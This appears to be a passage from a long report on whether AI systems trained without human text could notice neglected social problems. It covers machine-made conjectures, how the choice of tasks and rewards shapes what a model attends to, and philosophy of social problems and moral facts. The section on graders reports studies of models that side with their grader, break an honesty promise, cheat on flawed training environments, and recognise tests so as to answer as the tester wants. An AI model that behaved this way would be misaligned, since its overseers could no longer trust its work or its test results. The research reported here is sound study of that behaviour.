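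The conjecture was therefore true and took ten years to prove, but it is almost useless as an estimate. Its sharpness was also a poor guide to its usefulness, because the two sides are equal for only eight of the graphs it covers, none with more than seven points. The better estimate, *R*, was also a machine's conjecture, produced by Graffiti, the program that inspired TxGraffiti. Mathematicians proved it in 1991.

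Newer systems use language models and can draw on far more mathematics. In *PatternMiner*, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave agents five broad problems from a survey by the mathematician Richard Stanley. The agents generated examples, trained small models on them, and turned the patterns those models had learned into conjectures. They obtained new results on four of the problems. They most often arrived at a conjecture by changing the question they were working on, which happened 17 times. This supports the point about nesting, since nobody had given them those smaller questions.

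A person still had to step in at one decisive moment. An agent was studying a test that misses certain cases, and it kept finding cases that required the test to use five, then six, then seven dimensions. It hadn't seen that these examples suggested a better question. Zeng and colleagues directed it to look for a construction that covered every size, which led to a theorem that no fixed number of dimensions is enough.

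Other studies relied on opinions about the questions. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, generated 665 problems from 200 research directions in geometry. They found many that were unknown to experts and worth studying, but called the problems "not so exciting" overall. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, had agents start from 30 published papers, and some of the agents first mapped how earlier theorems built on one another. A mathematician who didn't know which agent had written which conjecture preferred the mapping agents' work for 8 of 12 papers. Nobody has proved any of these conjectures. The agents were also told that an interesting conjecture would teach something by connecting to or advancing known work, which steers them towards what mathematicians already study. *MECA* (2026)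 favoured existing work even more, because it tested whether its agent could recover the conclusions of existing articles without seeing them.

*First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a test of AI on unpublished research problems, says it has no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) has since made a start by studying which results mathematicians single out in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. A formula based on features such as the length of a theorem's proof ranked a main theorem above an ordinary one 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For definitions, the same kind of formula was right 61 percent of the time, and a language model acting as judge was right 55 percent of the time. Ranking definitions by how much later work used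 them was more accurate, at 68 percent.

A definition is a new concept, so this suggests that novelty is harder to judge in advance for concepts than for answers. New standards of success may be even harder to judge, though Gangloff didn't test them. A formula fitted to mathematicians' choices would also reproduce their oversights.

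## How human choices of task, data and reward carry human attention

Human oversights can reach an AI system that never reads a word of human writing, because people still make at least five choices about its training:

- *What it can observe.* AlphaFold learned from an archive of the proteins that laboratories had chosen to measure.
- *What it can do.* The AI Economist's agents never evaded tax, because the simulation gave them no way to hide income.
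- *What earns reward.* The hospital algorithm learned to predict costs, so it underrated sick patients who had received little care.
- *Which tasks it gets.* Anthropic's research agents worked on ten failures that people had already noticed and built tests for.
- *Which results people keep.* Mathematicians decided which of TxGraffiti's hundreds of conjectures were worth trying to prove.

Limits on observation and action are the hardest to overcome. For example, more of the same self-play probably wouldn't have taught KataGo to defend its rings. Rewards and tasks are less restrictive, since they leave a system able to notice other things but give it practice at only some of them. Designers can also let a language model choose the tasks, as OMNI does, but that model's judgement comes from human writing.

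### Which tasks companies pay for

The choice of tasks has quickly grown in importance, judging by the work of Scale AI, which helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models. Chetan Rane, its head of product for reinforcement learning environments, said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Six months earlier, the share was probably less than a quarter.

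An *environment* is a practice version of a task, with a way to score the result. To teach a model to use banking websites, for example, trainers build imitation pages that allow for almost every step a customer might take. Somebody has to decide that banking is worth this effort. Rane said that some AI companies were concentrating on coding, others on business customers, and others perhaps on consumers. He also saw "fundamental limitations" in how far training on one task helps with others. If he is right, it matters which tasks companies buy, because practice on banking websites won't make a model better at everything.

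*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies train their models extensively on coding. One likely reason is that code can be checked cheaply. Suppose a company has 2,000 tasks and its model attempts each one eight times in each of 30 rounds of training, producing 480,000 answers. If an automatic test costs a hundredth of a cent, checking them all costs $48. If a specialist spends ten minutes on each answer at $60 an hour, it costs $4.8 million. If the task is to design a housing policy that takes five years to show results, the scores would come too late for training, however much the company spent.

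Developers are extending this training to office work, but the easily checked parts still have an advantage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes one trained for "knowledge work". Its task score before penalties rose from 69.3 to 80.3 percent. Its score after penalties, which the training maximized, rose from 58.9 to 80.2 percent, so about half of that gain came from avoiding penalties. Badly formed requests to software tools fell from 0.56 per attempt to 0.001, almost entirely within the first 30 steps. Formatting is probably easy to learn as well as easy to check, so the scoring alone doesn't explain the speed.

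This neglect does not have to be intentional. A company that sells AI to banks has a reason to buy banking tasks, while parents whose children attend a damp school are unlikely to buy a training environment.

AI may also be narrowing the range of topics that scientists study. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 4.6 percent narrower. The researchers suggest that AI draws work towards subjects that already have plenty of data. Scientists in those subjects may also be quicker to adopt AI, so the comparison can't show how much of the narrowing AI caused. AlphaFold seems to have widened the range of topics in papers about what proteins do, perhaps because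 it supplied information about the proteins that lacked it.

### What a narrow request leaves out

People choose tasks again every time they write a request. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow request makes a model leave out a danger it would otherwise report. Each of 64 written radiology cases described a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When asked for all clinically significant findings, the four models tested reported the emergency nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the emergency in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent.

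A second experiment imitated a famous test in which people counting basketball passes fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. Shin added a yellow star to chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but mentioned it for nearly every image when asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected. Human experts have the same weakness. In an earlier study Shin cites, 83 percent of radiologists searching for nodules failed to report a gorilla in the scan.

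The ordinary request didn't forbid the models to mention a collapsed lung, so it is less convincing to object that they were only doing as they were told. That objection is fair for another of Shin's instructions, which told them to mention only the nodule, and which they all obeyed.

The omissions are also avoidable. Shin tested seven models, and one of the most capable reliably reported hazards despite a narrow task. In a trial with 24 cases, a separate model given an open-ended instruction to look for omissions restored every missing finding. But those findings were all emergencies that medicine already recognizes. Such an instruction may do little for problems that the model has never learned to treat as problems.

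### When a model attends to its grader

Training on rewards can also direct a model's attention towards its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that serves its grader behaves the same as one that serves its users whenever the grader rewards what users want.

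The team therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred option A and another authority preferred option B. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

gap = *R*₁ − *R*₂

where *R*₁ is how often the first copy chooses A and *R*₂ is how often the second does. A positive gap means that the model sides with its grader. To test the method, the team applied it to models that they had deliberately trained to please one particular authority. On short programming tasks, it picked out the right authority every time.

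They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty | Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leaders prefer finishing | Gap |
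|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding tests, the model also tended to side with the grader more as training progressed. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little, so a general increase in obedience is unlikely to explain the shift toward the grader.

The effect may not occur in all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after this kind of training, but didn't find the effect. Differences in the amount or type of training could explain the different results.

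A model's attention to a grader can also depend on the situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments the company could find. The model cheated on graded tasks. Elsewhere it was no worse than the ordinary version, unless a prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

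Training on more kinds of task could make models attend to graders even more, although it is the obvious remedy for a narrow choice of tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a simpler model.

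For example, suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly among its training environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 attempts of practice if there are ten environments, but only ten if there are a thousand. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 attempts, however many environments there are.

Developers can at least reduce open cheating. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 percent of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A low rate doesn't prove that a model isn't seeking reward, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognize such tests and choose the answer they think the tester wants. A model that seeks reward would probably raise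 a neglected problem only if it expected credit for doing so.

### How much a reward can pass on

Rewards carry far less information than text. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, so scores for the 480,000 answers in the example above would supply at most 480,000 bits, or 60 kilobytes. Ten trillion tokens of text would hold about 20 million times as much, even at one bit per token. Most of the information in the scores is also about what works rather than what people think. A reward therefore can't pass on thousands of separate human opinions as text does, although the tasks are often written in words and may pass on more.

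A tiny amount of information can greatly change what a system learns. If the designers of AlphaGo Zero had multiplied its reward by −1, a change that takes one bit to specify, it would have become very good at losing.

Small details of a reward can matter even when the checker never makes a mistake. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a small language model had to cite the smallest set of features sufficient for an answer. The first reward gave more weight to including necessary features than to leaving out unnecessary ones. Within 25 training steps, the share of answers with exactly the right set fell from 58 to 33 percent and the average number of unnecessary features rose from 0.5 to 2, while the reward rose slightly. The researchers then changed the weights so that an answer with unnecessary features always scored lower than the minimal one.

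The influence of rewards also depends on what a model already does. Biologists use the *replicator equation* to describe how a trait spreads through a population, and it works for behaviours during training too. With two competing behaviours, it is

d*x*/d*t* = *k* *a* *x* (1 − *x*)

Here *x* is the share of attempts that show one of the two behaviours, *a* is how much more reward it earns than the other, and *k* is the speed of learning. After time *t*, the odds of the behaviour grow by a factor of e^(*kat*), which is about 1,100 if *kat* is 7. A behaviour that started in one attempt in a thousand would then appear in just over half of attempts, while one that started in one in a million would reach only 0.1 percent.

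The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used an equation of this type to predict how much each part of a reward would improve. With the speed of learning set from a single training run, the predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

In a language model, text largely determines the starting value of *x*, and the reward determines *a*. When an assistant scheduling a school's cleaners mentions damp, that behaviour is rare and earns no extra reward, so training has no tendency to make it more common. It might even disappear. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggests that training can strengthen a model's initial habits when the reward favours neither option.

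*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) reports the same interaction in small models trained from scratch on a puzzle. The models had learned to hedge between a familiar rule and new evidence, as the player in their training data did. Rewards turned the hedging into firm decisions, in whichever direction earned more. When the right action was rare, a run had an even chance of learning it after about 35 groups of attempts that each included a success with that action. If the action succeeds once in a thousand attempts and each group has eight attempts, getting 35 such groups takes roughly 4,400 groups in total.

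Rewards can have broad effects when they favour a pattern that the model already has. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added to a model's usual training a small share of conversations testing traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone improved results on other subjects. Developers might be able to use the same approach to reward models for raising problems that nobody asked about, though the experiment's benchmarks covered other things, such as deception and sycophancy. Developers would still need a grader that could tell an important neglected problem from an irrelevant remark.

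### Letting users guide the reward

Silver and Sutton hope to make rewards depend less on designers' choices. In their proposal, a neural network computes the reward from the system's interactions with both its user and its surroundings. The system uses measured signals for everyday learning, and uses the user's later reports of satisfaction to adjust which signals it rewards. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning.

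This helps with problems that people feel but can't explain. Suppose a user is unwell every winter, and a sensor happens to record the bedroom's humidity. The system could learn to include humidity in the reward, although neither the user nor the designers had thought of it.

It would help much less with problems that affect someone else. A headteacher may be satisfied with an assistant that keeps heating bills low, while the children who cough in class have no way to give it feedback. Silver and Sutton compare their proposal to how people set goals for one another and revise them when they see harmful effects, and they accept that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. The revision depends on someone noticing the harm and being able to tell the system.

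*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this concern. In its model, a system that learns from human rewards comes to do a task as often as people in each situation reward that task. If they reward it 30 percent of the time, the system does it 30 percent of the time, and if they never reward it, the system stops doing it. Direct measurements could break this link, but only if part of the system's reward depends on them.

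### Whether people can leave the process altogether

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that human judgement is a permanent requirement for AI systems that serve human purposes. Part of their argument is a proof. Suppose two situations produce exactly the same internal record, but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help. For instance, someone who reads only a paper's bibliography can't tell whether a plausible entry refers to a real article.

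The proof applies neatly to neglect. If a town's records would look the same with or without damp in the school, no analysis of those records can reveal the damp. But what is missing is outside information, and a humidity sensor could provide it as well as a person could. Li and colleagues accept that sensors and automatic checks can do much of this work. They also calculate how far apart checks can be. If each step of a task is right with probability *p*, and a stretch between checks should be free of errors with probability τ, the longest stretch is

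*L* = ln τ / ln *p*

rounded down. For a *p* of 0.95 and a τ of 0.5, this gives 13 steps. At a *p* of 0.99 it gives 68, so better systems need fewer checks.

They consider the authority to set and change goals impossible to automate. This follows almost directly from their subject, since a system that serves human purposes needs people whose purposes it serves. An AI system can still notice a neglected problem and propose a new goal, which they describe as analysis and advice. They also say their framework can't judge whether the people in charge have legitimate standards. A council could keep full authority over its AI system and ignore every warning about the school.

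Letting a model choose its own reward is technically easy, but it doesn't necessarily broaden the model's attention. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small language model rate its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the ratings as its reward. The 60 runs used the same starting model and prompts but produced different personas. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, some professed love for the universe, and one praised its own answer as a perfect draft. Zhong calls this a toy project, and most of the prompts asked the model about itself, but the results suggest that without human criteria, chance and earlier training can determine what a model attends to.

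### The comparison with evolution

One objection comes from human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, and it gave people drives such as hunger, fear and affection for their children, but it didn't fix what they would come to care about. People use contraception, adopt unrelated children and campaign to protect whales. A system trained on a crude reward might likewise develop concerns its designers never considered.

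The comparison has some scientific basis. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, treat selection as a learning process in which a population gains information about its environment. Trained systems sometimes pursue something other than what earned them reward. In a well-known experiment mentioned by Højmark and colleagues, a program rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, because the coin had always been on that side.

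A system's rewards can also change as it learns. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024), artificial creatures in a simulated ecosystem updated their own rewards. They gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but turned out to harm them, and they responded sensibly to new objects. Because the harm was to their own survival, this is weak evidence that such creatures would come to care about anyone else.

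The reply refutes the claim that a reward permanently settles what a system will attend to. But it gives little reason to expect the new concerns to be good ones, since running to the right departs from the designers' goal as much as protecting whales would. Evolved drives also still influence human attention. People notice a child in danger nearby more readily than a thousand sick children far away, which is one way problems come to be neglected. When people did extend their concern to strangers and animals, they relied heavily on talking, arguing and writing, and a system trained without human text would lack that source of learning.

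## Whether recognizing a neglected social problem is an empirical or a moral judgement

Suppose an AI system tells a town council that damp in the primary school is a neglected social problem. That statement combines at least four claims, and a humidity sensor can support only some of them.

| Claim | What measurement can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The condition exists | How damp the classrooms are, and how many children cough | Which conditions are worth measuring |
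| It is bad | How much illness the damp causes | How bad that illness is compared with other harms |
| People can change it | What repairs cost and how well they work | What the council may fairly give up to pay for them |
| It gets less attention than it warrants | How much money, research or news coverage it gets | How much it warrants |

Whether the damp exists and whether repairs would work are mostly factual questions. How bad the damp is and how much attention it deserves also depend on values. Nobody can attend to everything, so inattention alone isn't neglect. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, gives the example of the number of hairs on your head at midnight on your next birthday, which you have no need to know. Calling something neglected therefore requires a standard for what people should attend to.

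### How one weight changes the answer

An invented example shows how much can depend on that standard. Problem A causes 60 units of harm and problem B causes 40, all of it to people. Problem C affects only animals and causes 100*w* units, where *w* is the weight we give to their suffering, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same as ours). A gets 50 percent of public attention, B gets 45 percent and C gets 5 percent.

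If attention should be proportional to harm, the share that C deserves is

100*w* / (60 + 40 + 100*w*) = *w* / (1 + *w*)

The table gives each problem's deserved share minus its actual share, in percentage points. A positive number means neglect.

| Weight given to animals | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.1 | +4.5 | −8.6 | +4.1 |
| 1 | −20 | −25 | +45 |

The measurements are the same in every row. At a weight of 0, A is the neglected problem and C gets 5 points too many. At a weight of 1, C is neglected and gets 45 points too few.

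People with different values can sometimes agree on which problems are neglected or get too much attention. B gets too much attention whatever weight we give animals, and C is neglected if we give animals more than a nineteenth of the weight we give people.

Facts can also reverse the answer. Suppose we decide that attention should follow the harm that people can *prevent*, and that they could prevent half of A, all of B and a tenth of C. At a weight of 1, the preventable harms are 30, 40 and 10 units. C's shortfall drops from 45 points to 7.5, and B is now neglected by 5 points.

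A system trained without human text could in principle measure everything here except *w* and the rule for dividing attention. Its reward would have to supply both, as the chosen objectives did for the programs that designed taxes. If the reward leaves animals out, *w* is 0, whether or not the designers thought about it.

### Whether a problem can exist before anyone complains

Sociologists have long disagreed about what a social problem is. On one view, it is a harmful condition, such as poverty or pollution, which researchers can identify by studying the harm, so a problem can exist without anyone having noticed it. But judging a condition harmful requires a standard, and the sociologist usually supplies it.

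Herbert Blumer argued in 1971 that a condition becomes a social problem when people collectively define it as one, and that it then has to win legitimacy, mobilize supporters and get an official response. Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse built a theory on a similar idea. Their *Social Problems* (1973) defines a social problem as a process in which people assert grievances and claims about a *putative* condition. "Putative" means that the sociologist takes no position on whether the condition is real. Under this definition, a false rumour about poisoned sweets could be a social problem, but damp housing that nobody had mentioned could not.

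Miller (2018), in *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems*, describes the many studies of claims-making that followed Spector and Kitsuse's theory of social problems. But Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, thinks the theory is still radical compared with most sociology of social problems. In a handbook chapter, Schneider also calls it the most analytically sound account of the last century, partly because it doesn't rely on sociologists' own judgements about what is wrong with society.

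In 1985, Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch objected that constructionist sociologists treated other people's claims as social products while making factual claims of their own. For instance, Spector and Kitsuse wrote that official views of marijuana changed although the drug itself stayed the same, which is a factual claim about the drug. Woolgar and Pawluch called this "ontological gerrymandering", because the sociologists drew the boundary between doubtful and accepted facts wherever it suited their argument. Puddephatt (2021), in *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker?*, describes one way to avoid the inconsistency, which is to treat everybody's claims as putative.

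Saying nothing about the condition itself would be consistent, but it would make it impossible to call anything neglected. Neglect is a mismatch between a condition and the attention it gets, so anyone who claims it has to describe the condition too. The untracked fishing vessels, for example, were at sea before anyone mapped them. Spector and Kitsuse's approach is useful for studying how conditions come to get attention, but it is poorly suited to deciding which ones deserve it.

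If social problems are harmful conditions, a system with good sensors could discover one by itself, provided someone had given it a standard of harm. If they instead consist of the claims people make about conditions, the system would have almost nothing to study, because most claims are made in words. Its report might still start a social problem if people took it up and began to campaign.

### Facts, values and mixed claims

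David Hume observed in 1740 that writers on morality tend to move from statements about what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. "The damp makes 40 children ill every winter" doesn't imply "The council ought to repair the school." The argument also needs a premise such as "The council ought to prevent children's illness when it can do so at a reasonable cost." On this view, a system trained only on measurements could represent every fact about the damp and still have no basis for calling it a problem.

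Hilary Putnam thought that people had turned Hume's distinction into too sharp a division. Words such as "cruel" both describe and evaluate. A historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion is explaining the rebellion and criticizing the king, and the two are hard to separate. Putnam argued that we can't apply the word "cruel" well unless we can at least imagine the point of view from which cruelty is bad. If so, a system that had never encountered that point of view might group the wrong acts together. It might classify surgery as cruel because it causes pain, and fail to recognize a quiet humiliation as cruel.

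Science contains many statements of this kind, which Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls *mixed claims*. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is an example, since researchers can test it only after deciding what well-being is. "Damp is a neglected cause of ill health in schools" is another.

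The philosopher Ernest Nagel hoped to keep science neutral by separating the two parts. Scientists would say only what follows *if* we adopt a given standard, as the table above does for each value of *w*. Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which standards to study. Psychologists alone use three main standards for well-being (a favourable balance of feelings, satisfaction with one's life, and functioning well), and religious and philosophical traditions offer many more. Researchers also make value judgements throughout their work, for instance when those studying children have to distinguish healthy from unhealthy parental involvement. One table could cover our example because it had a single unknown weight, but a real study might need hundreds of tables.

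Her other objection, which is more interesting for AI, is that scientists sometimes learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists came to regard a child's attachment to a carer as crucial to well-being because they had seen what institutions did to orphans. Researchers who followed people for long enough after a divorce began to treat it as a possible opportunity for growth as well as a loss. She quotes Elizabeth Anderson's answer to Hume that scientific theories don't follow logically from evidence either, yet evidence can support them. Evidence might support value judgements in the same way.

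This seems right but incomplete. The psychologists who studied the orphans already cared whether children were miserable. The facts improved their understanding of what is good for a child, but nobody had to learn from those facts that a child's good matters.

For mixed claims, Alexandrova proposes that researchers state the values behind their measures, check whether the result holds under competing values, and consult the people concerned if it doesn't. Results on important questions can fail this check. She cites a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, in which higher incomes improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether economic growth makes a country better off would then depend on which of the two is measured, though later research has disputed the result for emotions.

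Her example of consultation is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what a measure of national well-being should include. The final measure combines happiness and life satisfaction with indicators such as life expectancy and education. An AI system could be honest about its values by the same rules, but consultation would be difficult for one that had learned no human language. It could count votes, as the system that learned to share out coins did, but only on options that it or someone else had already thought of, and the animals in problem C can't vote.

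### How sexual harassment got its name

People can also suffer a wrong that has no generally understood name. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells the case that Fricker made famous in philosophy. Carmita Wood, a Black single mother of two, began working in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. After a promotion in 1971, she came into regular contact with a professor who kept touching her and making sexual gestures in front of her. The stress gave her chronic pain in one arm, which several doctors failed to relieve. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and left in 1974.

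When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had quit. She struggled to describe what had happened and said that her reasons were personal. The official turned her down, and she lost her appeal. In 1975 she asked Lin Farley, a former colleague, and Farley's feminist group for help. Every woman in the group had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it and chose the name "sexual harassment" for the subject.

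Fricker calls what happened at the benefits office a *hermeneutical injustice*. People need shared concepts to make themselves understood, and groups with little power have less influence on which concepts become shared. Their members may then be unable to explain an important experience to an employer, a police officer or a jury. A related wrong, *testimonial injustice*, occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little credit. Fricker argues that the two reinforce each other, because people who aren't believed contribute less to the shared concepts.

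The women's achievement was partly empirical, because they compared experiences and found evidence that the behaviour was common. It was partly conceptual, because they grouped touching, gestures and remarks under one heading. It was also moral, because the word "harassment" describes the behaviour as a wrong that someone commits, whereas "personal reasons" had made it sound like Wood's private difficulty.

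The moral part may have been less new than it looks. Maitra (2018) argues in *New Words for Old Wrongs* that labels such as this one let us see an experience as a new instance of a wrong we already recognize, but can also make it look more like the familiar wrong than it is. On this reading, the women of 1975 used a new concept to apply an old standard of success to something it had always covered. Many neglected problems could be of this type, which is encouraging for AI, since the programs in this report have been better at finding new concepts than new standards.

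Philosophers disagree about who lacked the concept. Fricker treats this as an extreme case, in which Wood could not fully make sense of the experience even to herself. According to Clanchy, critics reply that this is hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to seek out a feminist group in particular. It is much less controversial that she couldn't make the official understand. Rebecca Mason, in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011), places the gap in the concepts of dominant groups and points out that marginalized people may understand their experiences perfectly well while nobody else listens. Fricker accepts that many cases are like this and says her account always allowed for them.

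If the people who suffer from a problem already understand it, a few of them have probably described it in a pamphlet, letter or complaint. Such writing is so rare that it tends to have little effect on a language model, and it has none on a system trained without human text.

Records of outcomes would have been little help in Wood's case. The files would have listed her benefits claim as a resignation for personal reasons and the pain in her arm as having no known cause. Fricker also discusses a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love* who is stalked by a religious fanatic. He understands his situation well, but the police form has no box for it, so a model trained on such forms would learn that such stalking doesn't happen.

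A good model might still have detected that women who worked with certain men resigned unusually often and saw more doctors, which would have been a valuable lead. But low pay or long hours could produce the same pattern, so someone would have had to ask the women, as patients were asked in the knee-pain study.

A system can sometimes reduce a harm without recognizing it. Clanchy suggests that a generous universal basic income would have spared Wood the injustice at the benefits office, because she wouldn't have needed to explain herself to get money. An AI system rewarded for keeping people out of poverty might find the same policy without any concept of harassment, but that policy would not have stopped the professor from harassing her.

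### Noticing as part of morality

Some philosophers think much of morality happens before anyone makes a decision. In the 1960s, Iris Murdoch gave the example of a mother-in-law who considers her son's wife common, noisy and childish, but hides this opinion and treats her impeccably. In time the mother-in-law suspects she is snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. She comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and youthful. To rule out any change in behaviour, Murdoch supposes that the young couple have emigrated or that the daughter-in-law has died.

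Murdoch thought that the mother-in-law had made moral progress through careful and fair *attention*. If Murdoch was right, learning from outcomes has a serious limitation. The mother-in-law's behaviour hasn't changed, so a reward based on its results would be the same before and after her change of view. In practice, how we see people usually affects how we treat them, so a reward could indirectly favour a fairer view, as long as someone measured the right effects.

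Barbara Herman reached a related conclusion from Kant's ethics. Kant asks us to test the principle behind an action, but we have to notice what is morally important about a situation before we can form a principle to test. Herman argued that people notice these features using *rules of moral salience*, which they learn as children. In one of her examples, a kind person hurries to help someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night. The helper's kindness isn't enough to make them notice the signs of a theft.

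A language model picks up something like these rules from human writing, including their gaps. A system trained without text wouldn't inherit the gaps, but it would have to learn the rules from its rewards. Every game of Go ends with a result, and AlphaZero learned from those results which features of a position matter. It is harder to say whether life provides a similar signal for morality.

### Whether outcomes could teach the weights

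Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives what may be the best argument that moral facts can help explain events. Railton is a *naturalist*, who thinks they can do so because they are a kind of natural fact. He begins with a collapsed roof, which we might explain by saying that the rafters *ought* to have been thicker for that much snow. The "ought" is informative because roofs that fall short of the standard tend to collapse.

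Railton then looks for a social equivalent. A person's interests, in his account, are roughly what they would want for themselves if they had full and vivid information. An arrangement is morally right to the extent that it would be rational if the interests of everyone affected counted equally. A society that seriously discounts one group's interests builds up a potential for unrest, just as an underbuilt roof builds up strain. Signs may include alienation, low morale and a loss of respect for authority, and they can appear while everyone still believes the society is just. Pressure from the group and its allies may then push the society to take the group's interests into account.

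Railton mentions the revolts against feudalism and the campaigns for the vote, civil rights and collective bargaining. He also predicts that fair rules will develop earliest where nearly everyone can hurt everyone else, as with violence, theft and broken promises, and later where power is very unequal, as with slavery, caste and the treatment of women. This prediction fits history reasonably well. He concludes that we can use history, with caution, as something like experimental evidence about which arrangements are better.

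If Railton is right, strikes, resignations and riots could serve as a training signal for justice. A system trained without human text could learn from them that a society was ignoring some people's interests. Wood's resignation and the pain in her arm would have been weak signals of this kind.

The signal depends on power, though, as Railton is well aware. A group may be too scattered or too weak to organize, it may face overwhelming repression, or its members may have learned not to want what would be good for them. Plantation slavery in the Americas lasted for hundreds of years. As a rough illustration, which is not Railton's, suppose that

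unrest = ignored interests × ability to mobilize

A group of lorry drivers with 10 units of ignored interests and an ability of 0.5 produces 5 units of unrest. The children in the damp school, with 100 units and an ability of 0.01, produce 1 unit. A system that used unrest as its measure would attend to the drivers first. If it were rewarded for low unrest, it might also find that repression works, since repression reduces unrest without helping anyone.

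In a footnote, Railton discusses children and future generations, who can't mobilize. Pressure on their behalf has to come from people who have made these groups' interests part of their own, as parents do. The same would be true of animals, so the unrest over problem C would depend on how much people already care about animals. A system that learned *w* from that unrest would be learning human opinion indirectly. Railton doesn't claim that his theory offers anything better here, because he describes its point of view as impartial but human.

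Railton also makes equal weight for everyone part of his definition of rightness, rather than deriving it from unrest. Outcomes can show that a society has departed from equal treatment, but not that equal treatment is the correct standard. Railton accepts that no one can prove a definition. He thinks we should judge this one by whether it captures what we mean by "right" and helps to explain what happens. A sceptic can answer that ignored interests and the power to protest already explain the unrest, so calling the situation wrong adds nothing. Railton replies that chemists can use valence to explain the bonds between atoms, and nobody concludes that valence is useless because physics accounts for it.

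In 2006, Sharon Street based the sceptical case on evolution. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, such as their own children's survival. Anyone who believes in moral truths that don't depend on our attitudes therefore has to explain why evolved values would match them. The match might be a coincidence, but that would be remarkable luck. Detecting moral truths might have helped our ancestors survive, but it is simpler to suppose that those who cared for their children left more descendants. A naturalist can reply that interests are ordinary facts, which we had good reason to detect. Street answers that we still rely on our evolved values when we decide that these facts are the moral ones.

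The argument applies to trained systems at least as well as to people. A system's weights would reflect whatever its training rewarded, so good performance in training would not be evidence that they were correct. Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. If she is right, the data contain no correct *w* for a system to discover, and *w* can only follow from the system's attitudes or from ours.

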